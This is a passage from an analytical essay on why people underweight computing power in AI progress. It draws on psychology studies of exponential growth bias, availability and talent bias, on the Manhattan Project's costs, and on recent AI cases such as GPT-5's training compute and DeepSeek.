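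Better arithmetic might not remove all the resistance, since Meikle and Bonner found that people can predict rapid progress and still reject its implications.

A simple experiment could test whether people underestimate exponential growth more when the subject is AI hardware. Researchers would give everyone the same numbers, tell half of them that the numbers describe a savings account and the other half that they describe AI chips, and ask for the value after four years. If both groups gave the same low answers, ordinary exponential growth bias would be enough to explain them. If the AI chip group gave even lower answers, something about AI or hardware would have to explain the difference.

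### Helping people multiply

The simplest correction is to state a quantity's doubling time instead of its growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some participants learned the daily growth rate of an infectious disease and others its doubling time. The correct answers are based on 974 cases growing for 30 days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median when told the growth rate | Median when told the doubling time | Share biased, rate vs doubling time |
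|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow spread (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% vs 41% |
| Cases with fast spread (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% vs 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% vs 87% |

Doubling times helped a great deal, but the median answer for fast spread was 256,000, still only a quarter of the correct figure. The median equals 1,000 doubled eight times instead of the correct ten.

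The last question most resembles dividing the credit for AI progress, because both require comparing what happened with what would have happened under slower growth. People did worst on this question, even when growth was expressed as doubling times. AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question about cheaper hardware, and lay people might find it even harder.

The way people state a growth rate can also hide how fast something grows. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". A borrower who adds 1% of the original sum for each day expects to owe less than five times that sum after a year, but the debt would grow almost 38-fold. The shorter the period, the more compounding people can miss. If Fiona hears that compute doubles about every five months and still adds a fixed amount for each period, her four-year estimate falls from 17-fold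 to about 10-fold. Stating growth as a doubling time helps only because many people who hear one do keep doubling.

Working through the growth in steps also helps. In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of coronavirus cases and that it doubled every three days. Some participants estimated only the number 15 days later. Others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and their final estimates were 173% higher. They also supported social distancing more, so correcting their estimates apparently changed their opinion about policy.

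In a separate study by Lammers and colleagues, a three-sentence warning about the bias worked too. This seems to contradict the finding that people who know about the error still make it, but the warning also gave the doubling time, which may explain most of its effect. The researchers suspect that people were unusually ready to learn because the virus threatened them personally, and few people feel personally threatened by training compute.

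Charts are a less certain remedy. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of how $100 grows over time, and it had no effect on their answers. On a *logarithmic* chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. Ciccione and colleagues found that using this scale reduced the bias, and so did showing a smooth curve instead of scattered points. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports a similar benefit in an experiment with 122 people.

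On a logarithmic scale, the step from one unit to ten looks as large as the step from one million to ten million, so people who don't read the axis can mistake a straight line for slow, steady progress. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that either kind of scale can seriously distort people's interpretation when it doesn't suit the context. Specialists usually plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to see whether the trend has changed but hard to see how much compute has been added. A newspaper would do better to print the numbers as well, such as 5, 25, 125 and 625.

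### When do exponential trends end?

Someone can do the arithmetic correctly and still make a low forecast because they expect the growth to stop. Fiona might know that fivefold growth leads to 625 but still say 17 for this reason. No quantity can grow fivefold a year forever, and many trends that begin exponentially turn out to be *sigmoids*, S-shaped curves that level off. An epidemic, for instance, slows when few people are left to infect.

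It is hard to see such a slowdown coming in the data. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When compute is at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in scattered data. If compute had started out growing fivefold a year, it would reach half the ceiling sixteen months later. People who claim to see the trend slowing are therefore often looking at noise, although those who expect it to continue can turn out to be wrong with little notice.

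Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that forecasters tend to predict the end of a trend too early. The United Nations, he writes, kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Year after year, official projections showed new solar installations levelling off, but they continued to grow. (He attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", but the "WEO" on the chart stands for the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*.) His AI example is a chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. By his account, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to the data in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released landed well above their curve.

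These cases show that people have repeatedly predicted the end of a trend too early. They don't show how common the mistake is, because Alexander picked the worst examples he knew. He also describes a trend that did end, the rise in the airspeed record. The record rose through several generations of engine, each replaced by a better one after it reached its limit, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. The METR case depends on a single new model and is about what AI systems can do, not how much compute they use.

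For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who encounters a trend at a random point in its life has an even chance of being in the first half. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the median forecast is another seven. On the same assumptions, the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

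The rule works badly for compute because we know too much about what limits it. The growth of training compute since 2010 has lasted about sixteen years, and another sixteen at fivefold a year would multiply compute about 150 billion times. Even if each calculation became a thousand times cheaper, a training run that costs $178 million today would cost more than 200 times the world's current annual output. Alexander would probably agree, since he offers the rule only for cases of true ignorance and thinks it better to study the process behind a trend. He says forecasters who have done this for AI expect the current pace to last another few years.

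He also thinks that anyone who says the trend will stop short of some level should explain either what will stop it or why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is a fair demand, and it gives us a way to tell a reasoned low forecast from a biased one. A person who names a limit, such as money or electricity, and estimates when compute will reach it has thought seriously about compute. The claim that all exponentials end is not by itself a reason to prefer 17 to 625.

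Trends can also slow without stopping. The tournament forecasters who doubted that compute could keep growing at the pace OpenAI reported in 2018 were right, but it still grew four- to fivefold a year, and their forecasts were far too low.

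## Why might progress be credited to ideas and people more than to machines?

Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate both hardware and algorithms, so it can't explain why they would credit AI progress to inventors more than to chips. They may do so because they remember inventors more easily than machinery, admire talent and sudden insight, or believe they already understand a product and so never look for a missing cause. Psychologists have studied all three habits in experiments, but not by asking people what makes AI improve. The closest well-documented case comes from the history of physics.

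### The physicists and the factories

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, makes most people think of physicists at Los Alamos, such as Robert Oppenheimer and Richard Feynman. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, looked at where the money went instead. He used an existing table of costs, which comes to nearly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945:

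| Part of the project | Purpose | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and others | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 4% |
| Other research and development | | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy water | | 3% |

Wellerstein concludes that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for producing uranium and plutonium. The four production plants account for 74%, or 82% with the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge. The total leaves out some spending, such as the $76 million in 1996 dollars that the air force spent on adapting 46 bombers and training their crews, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The whole project cost about $20 billion in the same dollars, so including this would hardly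 change the shares.

Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that he deplored his and his colleagues' tendency to pretend that "with our own hands we actually did this job". Wellerstein gives three reasons why people still credit the bomb to the scientists. The bomb became a symbol of where science could lead. Stories about brilliant people racing to solve a puzzle are also more fun than stories about very large buildings. Finally, secrecy shaped what the government published. It could safely release the basic physics, which physicists all over the world already knew, but its official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the plants.

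A historian suggested these reasons but didn't test them or count how often books mention each site. If secrecy was the main reason, the public gave the factories too little credit because nobody had told them about the hard engineering. AI companies can leave the public similarly uninformed when they release a model without saying how much compute they used to train it.

The factories also employed many people. In a comment under his post, Wellerstein says that about 130,000 people worked on the project, or nearly one American in a thousand. The public remembered a few names and forgot most of these people, along with the machines.

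### Why a share of cost is not a share of credit

The bomb required both a design and either uranium or plutonium, so it would be wrong to conclude that the physicists deserve 4% of the credit. The psychologist Daniel Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, quotes a definition of a cause by the philosopher J. L. Mackie that fits this situation. A cause is one part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. The set wouldn't be enough without that part, but a different set might have produced the same result.

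The Manhattan Project had two such sets. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used enriched uranium from Oak Ridge, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium from Hanford. The three enrichment plants took 53% of the budget, but the United States could have built the plutonium bomb without them, because Hanford's reactors ran on natural uranium. Los Alamos designed both bombs, so the project needed its cheap laboratory more than its most expensive plants. The government also spent $27 million on back-up heavy water plants and hardly used their output.

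An input's share of a budget depends on its price as well as on how much it contributes. If enrichment had been ten times cheaper, the plants would have taken a much smaller share of the budget, but the Hiroshima bomb would have needed just as much uranium. An AI company may spend far more on chips than on the researcher whose idea makes them useful, but its accounts don't show how much worse its models would be without the chips or without the researcher. The estimates of compute's share described earlier avoid this problem by relating changes in compute to changes in performance.

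How much credit each cause deserves also depends on the comparison. Wellerstein argues that German scientists weren't far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to industrial production. Industry therefore explains most of the difference between Germany and the United States. Physics explains much more of the difference between the United States in 1935 and in 1945, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission in 1935. Similarly, compute accounts for most of the difference between models whose developers know much the same methods, but less of the difference between today's models and those of a decade ago.

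People now use Wellerstein's percentages in arguments about AI. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites them to argue that even a building full of geniuses depends on an industry. But his article also describes how the Wright brothers earned their fame. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River. Moravec's remark that anything will fly with enough power was therefore too simple even for aeroplanes. The Wrights, with a less powerful engine, had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and understood that a pilot must constantly correct an unstable machine.

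### Why names come to mind more easily than chips

Suppose Gita reads about AI in the newspaper for a year, and then a friend asks her why AI has improved so much. She remembers an interview with a chief executive, the launch of a chatbot and a profile of a young researcher. She doesn't remember a training run, because no reporter watched one. If she relies on what she remembers to judge what mattered, she will credit people and products.

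The *availability heuristic* is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it by asking 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words like "king" are easier to think of than words like "joke", and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

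Their experiment on fame is closer to Gita's situation. Participants heard a recorded list of 39 names. In some versions, 19 were very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 were less famous men. In others, the men were the famous ones. One group wrote down the names they could remember, and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group of 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

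These participants were judging how many names they had heard, which had a correct answer, rather than which of several causes had contributed most to a result. Gita could remember ten researchers and no data centres and still conclude that the data centres mattered more.

A third experiment is a little closer to judgements about causes, because it tested which things people remember as going together. Tversky and Kahneman played a list of word pairs to 68 people, who then said whether each pair had come up two or three times. They gave higher counts to natural pairs, such as "knife" and "fork", than to pairs like "head" and "fork" that had come up just as often. If the word "breakthrough" makes Gita think of a genius more readily than a data centre, she may overestimate how often she has read about breakthroughs and geniuses together. That could make geniuses seem like the usual cause of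 breakthroughs, although nobody has tested this step.

People also misjudge how common different causes of death are. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders, but the errors alone don't prove it. Deaths are also much easier to count than the contributions of compute and algorithms.

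If Gita relies on availability, her opinion should change with what she reads. For instance, if a company planned a data centre in her town, she might give compute more credit without learning anything about how it improves AI. Availability therefore can't explain a permanent bias against machines. It also makes memorable machines seem important, which may be one reason people called Deep Blue's victory "brute force".

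### What would a count of AI news show?

The availability explanation assumes that the news gives people many more examples of inventors and launches than of computing hardware. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI stories mention computing power versus individuals and breakthroughs. Without such a count, we can't tell whether Gita's memory distorts what she read or accurately reflects one-sided coverage.

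Counting words wouldn't be enough to show what an article credits for progress. Mukunda's article names more than a dozen people, including Oppenheimer, Feynman and the heads of two AI companies, and refers to computing power only a few times. A word count would classify it as a story about great minds, although Mukunda argues that great minds get too much credit. Counting could also overstate the credit given to computing power, because a newspaper might publish fifty articles about the local drawbacks of data centres and never mention that training compute makes AI better.

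Researchers would therefore need to count only the passages in which a journalist explains why a system improved, and record the causes given. They would also need to separate launch news from technical reporting, since readers may see far more launch news. Even then, a one-sided count would show only what people had read. To show that the coverage affected their beliefs, researchers would need to find that people who read different coverage gave different explanations, and preferably to assign the coverage at random.

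### Talent and sudden insight

People may also prefer explanations that involve talent. *Naturals and strivers* (Tsay and Banaji, 2011) asked 103 professional or conservatory-trained musicians to judge two pianists. The musicians read a short profile of each pianist and listened to 20 seconds of her playing. One profile described a "natural" who had shown great ability early on, and the other a "striver" who had worked hard. The profiles differed in only three sentences, and both clips came from one pianist's recording.

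The musicians said that training mattered more than innate ability, rating training 7.8 out of 9 and innate ability 7.1. But they rated the natural as more talented than the striver (7.2 against 6.9), more likely to succeed and more worth hiring. They did expect the striver to be better at overcoming obstacles.

A second experiment compared 78 trained musicians with 106 people who had little or no musical training. The trained group again rated the natural's achievement higher, at 7.0 against 6.4, while the others showed no reliable preference. Tsay and Banaji report an effect size of 0.79, which would mean the gap was about four-fifths as large as the typical spread of the ratings, but the averages and standard deviations they report give only about 0.45. In a third experiment, 549 people each judged only one pianist. The trained musicians preferred the natural's performance, with an effect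 size of 0.35, and the less experienced people again showed no reliable preference.

These results are weak evidence for claims about non-specialists, because non-specialists correspond to the untrained listeners. If the same pattern holds in AI, researchers should be the ones who overvalue brilliant ideas. That would fit Moravec's complaint about their snobbery better than it would fit a lay bias.

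Tsay and Banaji mention finding similar preferences in sport, dance and business. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *New research highlights early bias toward talented naturals over hard workers*, Tsay and other colleagues later found that children as young as five thought it was better to learn from naturals. These results suggest that the preference isn't limited to music, but Tsay was involved in all of them, so they aren't independent replications. The result for children also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that untrained adults had no such preference, although the children were choosing a teacher instead of judging a performance.

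In *Light Bulbs or Seeds?* (published online in 2016), Kristen Elmore and Myra Luna-Lucero studied the belief in sudden insight. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?*, 345 participants each read one of three passages about Alan Turing's idea for a computing machine. One passage said the idea struck him like a light bulb that had suddenly turned on, and another described it as a seed that took root and eventually bore fruit. Those who read the light bulb passage judged the idea more exceptional than those who read the seed passage.

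The effect of the metaphor depended on the inventor. In a further test, 426 adults read about an invention in radio communication, which some passages credited to George Antheil and others to Hedy Lamarr. People thought Antheil was more of a genius when his idea was compared to a light bulb, but thought Lamarr was more of a genius when hers was compared to a seed. So people don't always prefer sudden insight, and what impresses them may depend on stereotypes about the inventor. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a metaphor matters. The light bulb is also a poor symbol of effortless genius, since Thomas Edison reportedly needed about a thousand attempts to make one that worked.

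All these experiments compared one kind of human achievement with another, whether two pianists or two ideas, one described as a light bulb and the other as a seed. To apply the results to AI, we have to assume that people regard a clever algorithm as natural talent and a huge training run as mere hard work. Some may, but others may find a building full of chips more impressive than an equation. Admiring something is also different from believing it caused the progress. Gita could think a new algorithm beautiful and still know that most of the improvement came from a larger computer.

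### Feeling that nothing is missing

Henry uses a chatbot every day. If someone asks why it has improved, he says it has read more of the internet and its programmers have become cleverer. Both reasons are partly true, and together they feel like a complete explanation to him, so he has no reason to look for another cause.

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the tendency to think we understand how something works in more detail than we do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their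 grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Non-specialists may credit ideas and people more than machines partly because they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who holds a phone and a wireless speaker and asks, "How does this work?" They want to know how to connect the two, not how short-range radio operates. Henry is good at getting useful answers from his chatbot, and he may mistake this skill for knowledge of what made the chatbot better. He can also ask the chatbot about itself, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that such easy access to answers may strengthen the illusion, because people feel they know whatever they can look up.

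But the illusion doesn't explain why Henry leaves out compute in particular. Someone else could feel just as sure that chatbots improved because companies bought more chips, and leave out algorithms. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a bias against hardware may arise because people focus on a device's visible parts and neglect its hidden ones. A data centre is hidden from someone typing on a phone, but so is an algorithm, and a data centre is at least a physical place.

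Meyers and colleagues also found that trying to explain something isn't the only reason people in the standard experiment lower their ratings of how well they understand it. In their first study, 240 participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the devices they hadn't explained as well as for the one they had. In a second study, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had given an explanation. A third study, with 264 people, had similar results with topics as different as zips, snow and trade with China.

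Trying to explain something therefore makes people more modest about their knowledge, but the modesty seems to extend beyond the thing they tried to explain. If Henry tried to explain why chatbots have improved, he might feel less sure of himself without realising that he had forgotten computing power. He might feel the same after trying to explain how a zip works. Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

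People's written explanations could show whether they notice a particular missing cause, which ratings of their confidence can't. Researchers could ask people to describe, step by step, how a company turns last year's chatbot into this year's, and record who mentions computing power without prompting. They could then ask everyone whether anything important was missing. People who then added computing power would have known about it but not thought of it at first. People who still left it out would either be unaware of its role or think it unimportant.

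## When is it right to give computing power less weight?

Henry leaves computing power out of his explanation because it never occurs to him. Other people have thought about it carefully and still expect little from it, sometimes correctly. Giving it less weight makes sense when nobody has a method that can use more of it, when developers can't afford to keep increasing it, or when the improvement comes from something else.

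### Waiting for a method

More compute helps only programs that do better with more calculation. A spelling checker that looks up each word in a dictionary finds the same mistakes even if the computer is a thousand times as fast. In the formula from the first section, its *b* is zero, so growth in compute doesn't improve its performance.

If no known method for a task keeps improving with more compute, faster computers alone are no reason to expect progress on that task, and it is sensible to wait for a new idea. Any disagreement has to be about whether such a method is known, and the answer depends on the task and the date.

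In chess, it was already wrong to give computing power little weight by the early 1980s, because search programs played better on faster machines. For recognising objects in photographs, it seemed right until 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics chips, won the field's main contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. That one win didn't show that still larger networks would keep improving. For language models, that evidence came in 2020 with the first large-scale scaling laws, which measured how performance improved as compute increased. People who expected little from compute in language processing had good grounds in 2010, but by 2021 they needed a reason to think that the measured curve would soon flatten.

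Even in 2010, the argument justified waiting but not confidence that the wait would be long. When computers are slow, researchers can miss the methods that would make use of fast ones, as happened in vision research in the 1970s. Methods also differ in how well they use additional compute. Gundlach and colleagues added a second layer to their LSTM, an obvious way to have it do more calculation, and it did worse than a single layer at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried.

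As late as 2018, many researchers seem to have had more compute than they needed. Stanford University's DAWNBench contest challenged teams to train an image-recognition network quickly and cheaply. The first entry took ten days and cost $1,112. Within a year, the best entries took 18 minutes for $35 or 30 minutes for $14. Better chips, and more of them, explain part of the improvement, but training time on one set of eight chips also fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. The winners mostly used techniques that other people had already published. If a shortage of compute had been holding researchers back, they would probably have adopted these techniques already.

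But this problem was nearly solved, and it needed about ten thousand times less compute than AlphaGo. A few laboratories could be badly short of chips while everyone else had plenty.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

People who take compute seriously can also expect too much of it. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, the source of the short doubling time that some of the tournament's forecasters doubted. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.5 months (which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4). If it had doubled every two years, as the number of components on a chip roughly did, it would have grown only about sixfold.

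Ryan Carey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could keep up this pace for only a few years. The amount of compute that a dollar buys was growing four to twelve times more slowly than the compute in the largest runs, so the growth came mostly from higher spending. On those figures, the cost of the largest run was rising six- to ninefold a year. If the largest run cost $10 million, the largest run three years later would cost between $2 billion and $7 billion.

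He did expect the trend to pass some interesting milestones first, such as a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in 18 years. That is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, but estimates for the brain vary enormously, so nobody could say what passing the milestone would achieve.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, concluded that the discovery that compute had grown so fast was a reason to expect slower AI progress once the growth slowed down. People had already seen how much AI had improved since 2012. If the improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, then each increase in compute had improved AI less than they thought. Suppose that scores on a test rose by 11 points, and an observer believed that compute had grown a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Leaving algorithms aside, each tenfold increase would seem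 to be worth 5.5 points. If the observer then learned that compute had grown by 5.5 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would seem to be worth only 2 points.

Garfinkel uses the same fact to argue that compute deserves more credit for past progress and that we should expect less from it in the future. The argument applies best to people who forecast by extrapolating from past progress. Someone who thinks AI needs a fixed amount of compute to match a person would conclude the opposite, because systems are approaching that amount sooner than expected. The argument also assumes that we can measure past progress well. If we can't, we might have underestimated that progress rather than overestimated the value of compute.

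Later data gave a much longer doubling time than OpenAI's. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or doubled about every six months. OpenAI's series was short and ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than almost any earlier program, so this single program had a large effect on the growth rate.

The difference between a three-month doubling time and a six-month one matters a great deal over several years. AlphaGo Zero used about 10²³ FLOP. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from there to February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, gives a training run of about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute given earlier. Carey was right that the pace couldn't last, and Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 was far more careful because she asked what companies could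 pay.

### A smaller run for a better model

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests. The following month, Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train the newer model. This was an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't published either figure. If it is correct, better models don't always come from bigger training runs.

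Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had put more effort into post-training. One post-training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Reasoning models learn this way. Developers had previously used little compute for reinforcement learning, so even a large increase added little to the total. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 9 units, while increasing pre-training tenfold adds 900. OpenAI could therefore get a better result with less total compute by applying much more reinforcement learning to a smaller model.

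This opportunity shrinks as developers use it. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, increasing it tenfold takes as much additional compute as increasing pre-training tenfold. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The new method seems to have sped up progress. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that the acceleration came at different times in different laboratories. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement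 learning later.

More compute didn't bring the sudden leaps that some people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought greatly expanded reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress in 2025. He found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was doubling faster, about every 135 days compared with 185 days in 2024. But he saw no very large jumps, despite the growth in reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

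### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, with data that help to separate pre-training from what comes after it. The data show the loss of OpenAI's models before post-training, measured on code the models hadn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%.

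From 2023 to late 2025, it was right to say that bigger pre-training runs were no longer the main cause of OpenAI's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

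It would have been wrong to say that pre-training had reached its limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the loss curve as confirmation that pre-training still works. According to OpenAI, its mathematical breakthroughs began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, which means the model typically gave a probability of 47% to what came next in the text.

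The curve doesn't show how much of the recent fall came from compute. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed, and a smaller part to help from AI systems. The measurement is also open to question. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the first scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

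### Has compute lost importance or moved?

Pre-training compute became less important for a while. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model making attempts, and each attempt uses compute. Reasoning models also use extra compute at inference. The idea of training models to reason deserves a great deal of credit, and it works by giving developers a new way to turn compute into better answers.

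This extra calculation now has a substantial cost, which would not appear in a table of training compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was about $23,000 a day.

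OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median respondent would give up as much as 40% of their team or 30% of their team's compute. Respondents seem to value a given share of their compute more than the same share of their colleagues, although they also said that people had contributed most of the main ideas behind the latest models.

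Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, argues more broadly against relying on scale in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She says the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict its usefulness, and small models now regularly beat older ones many times their size. She expects larger gains from better data, computation when a model is used, and systems that adapt to their users.

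One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model less than a year older, with 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. This is good evidence that performance depends on more than size, but the difference in parameters overstates the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives a training compute of 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama was therefore 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. That reduction is still impressive, and better methods and data must explain it.

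Hooker's criticism works best against the idea that a developer can simply keep making models bigger. It is weaker as a claim that compute matters less, since the calculations a model does when someone uses it are also compute.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's shares

In January 2025 many investors seemed to decide that AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its V3 model a month earlier. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. On 20 January the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and many people repeated the figure of under $6 million as the price of catching up with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares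 fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had ever had.

The figure covered much less than people assumed. DeepSeek's report stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excluded salaries and, because it was based on a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. Nor did it include the additional training for R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Comparing the figure with an American company's entire budget was therefore misleading.

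DeepSeek-V3 was cheap compared with its rivals, but training it still took a lot of computing power. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly seven million times the amount used to train AlexNet.

Nvidia's shares may have fallen because investors concluded that compute mattered less than they had thought. If DeepSeek could match a leading model with so little of it, other companies had bought too many chips and would buy fewer. Another interpretation is that investors overreacted, because a better method makes every chip more useful and so gives companies a reason to buy more. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made this argument at the time by referring to the *Jevons paradox*. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines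 became more efficient.

The right reading depends on what developers do with the savings. So far, the leading laboratories have used them to train better models. DeepSeek also wanted more compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was American restrictions on advanced chips, not money.

Nvidia's shares had recovered by that summer, and the largest technology companies kept increasing their spending on data centres. This fits the second reading but doesn't prove it. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, which also depends on competitors, export rules and how long customers can keep paying.

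### Do benchmarks exaggerate the returns?

Most claims about what compute has achieved rely on test scores. If the scores exaggerate how useful AI systems have become, a person who expects little practical benefit from more compute may be right. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made this argument in November 2026 in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares forecasts based on tests with records of how AI systems perform inside the companies that build them.

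On METR's tests, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Forecasters estimate the figure for other models from an index of test scores, and these estimates are far longer than the tasks that agents reliably complete at work:

| Company | Tasks agents complete 80% of the time at work | Estimate from test scores |
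|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, so he wasn't choosing the least favourable number. Some gap was to be expected, because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. But the actual gap is much larger than tenfold.

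A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At the rate Greenblatt reported for 2025, AI systems would close it in less than two years. Naam anticipates this reply and says that AI is improving more slowly on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

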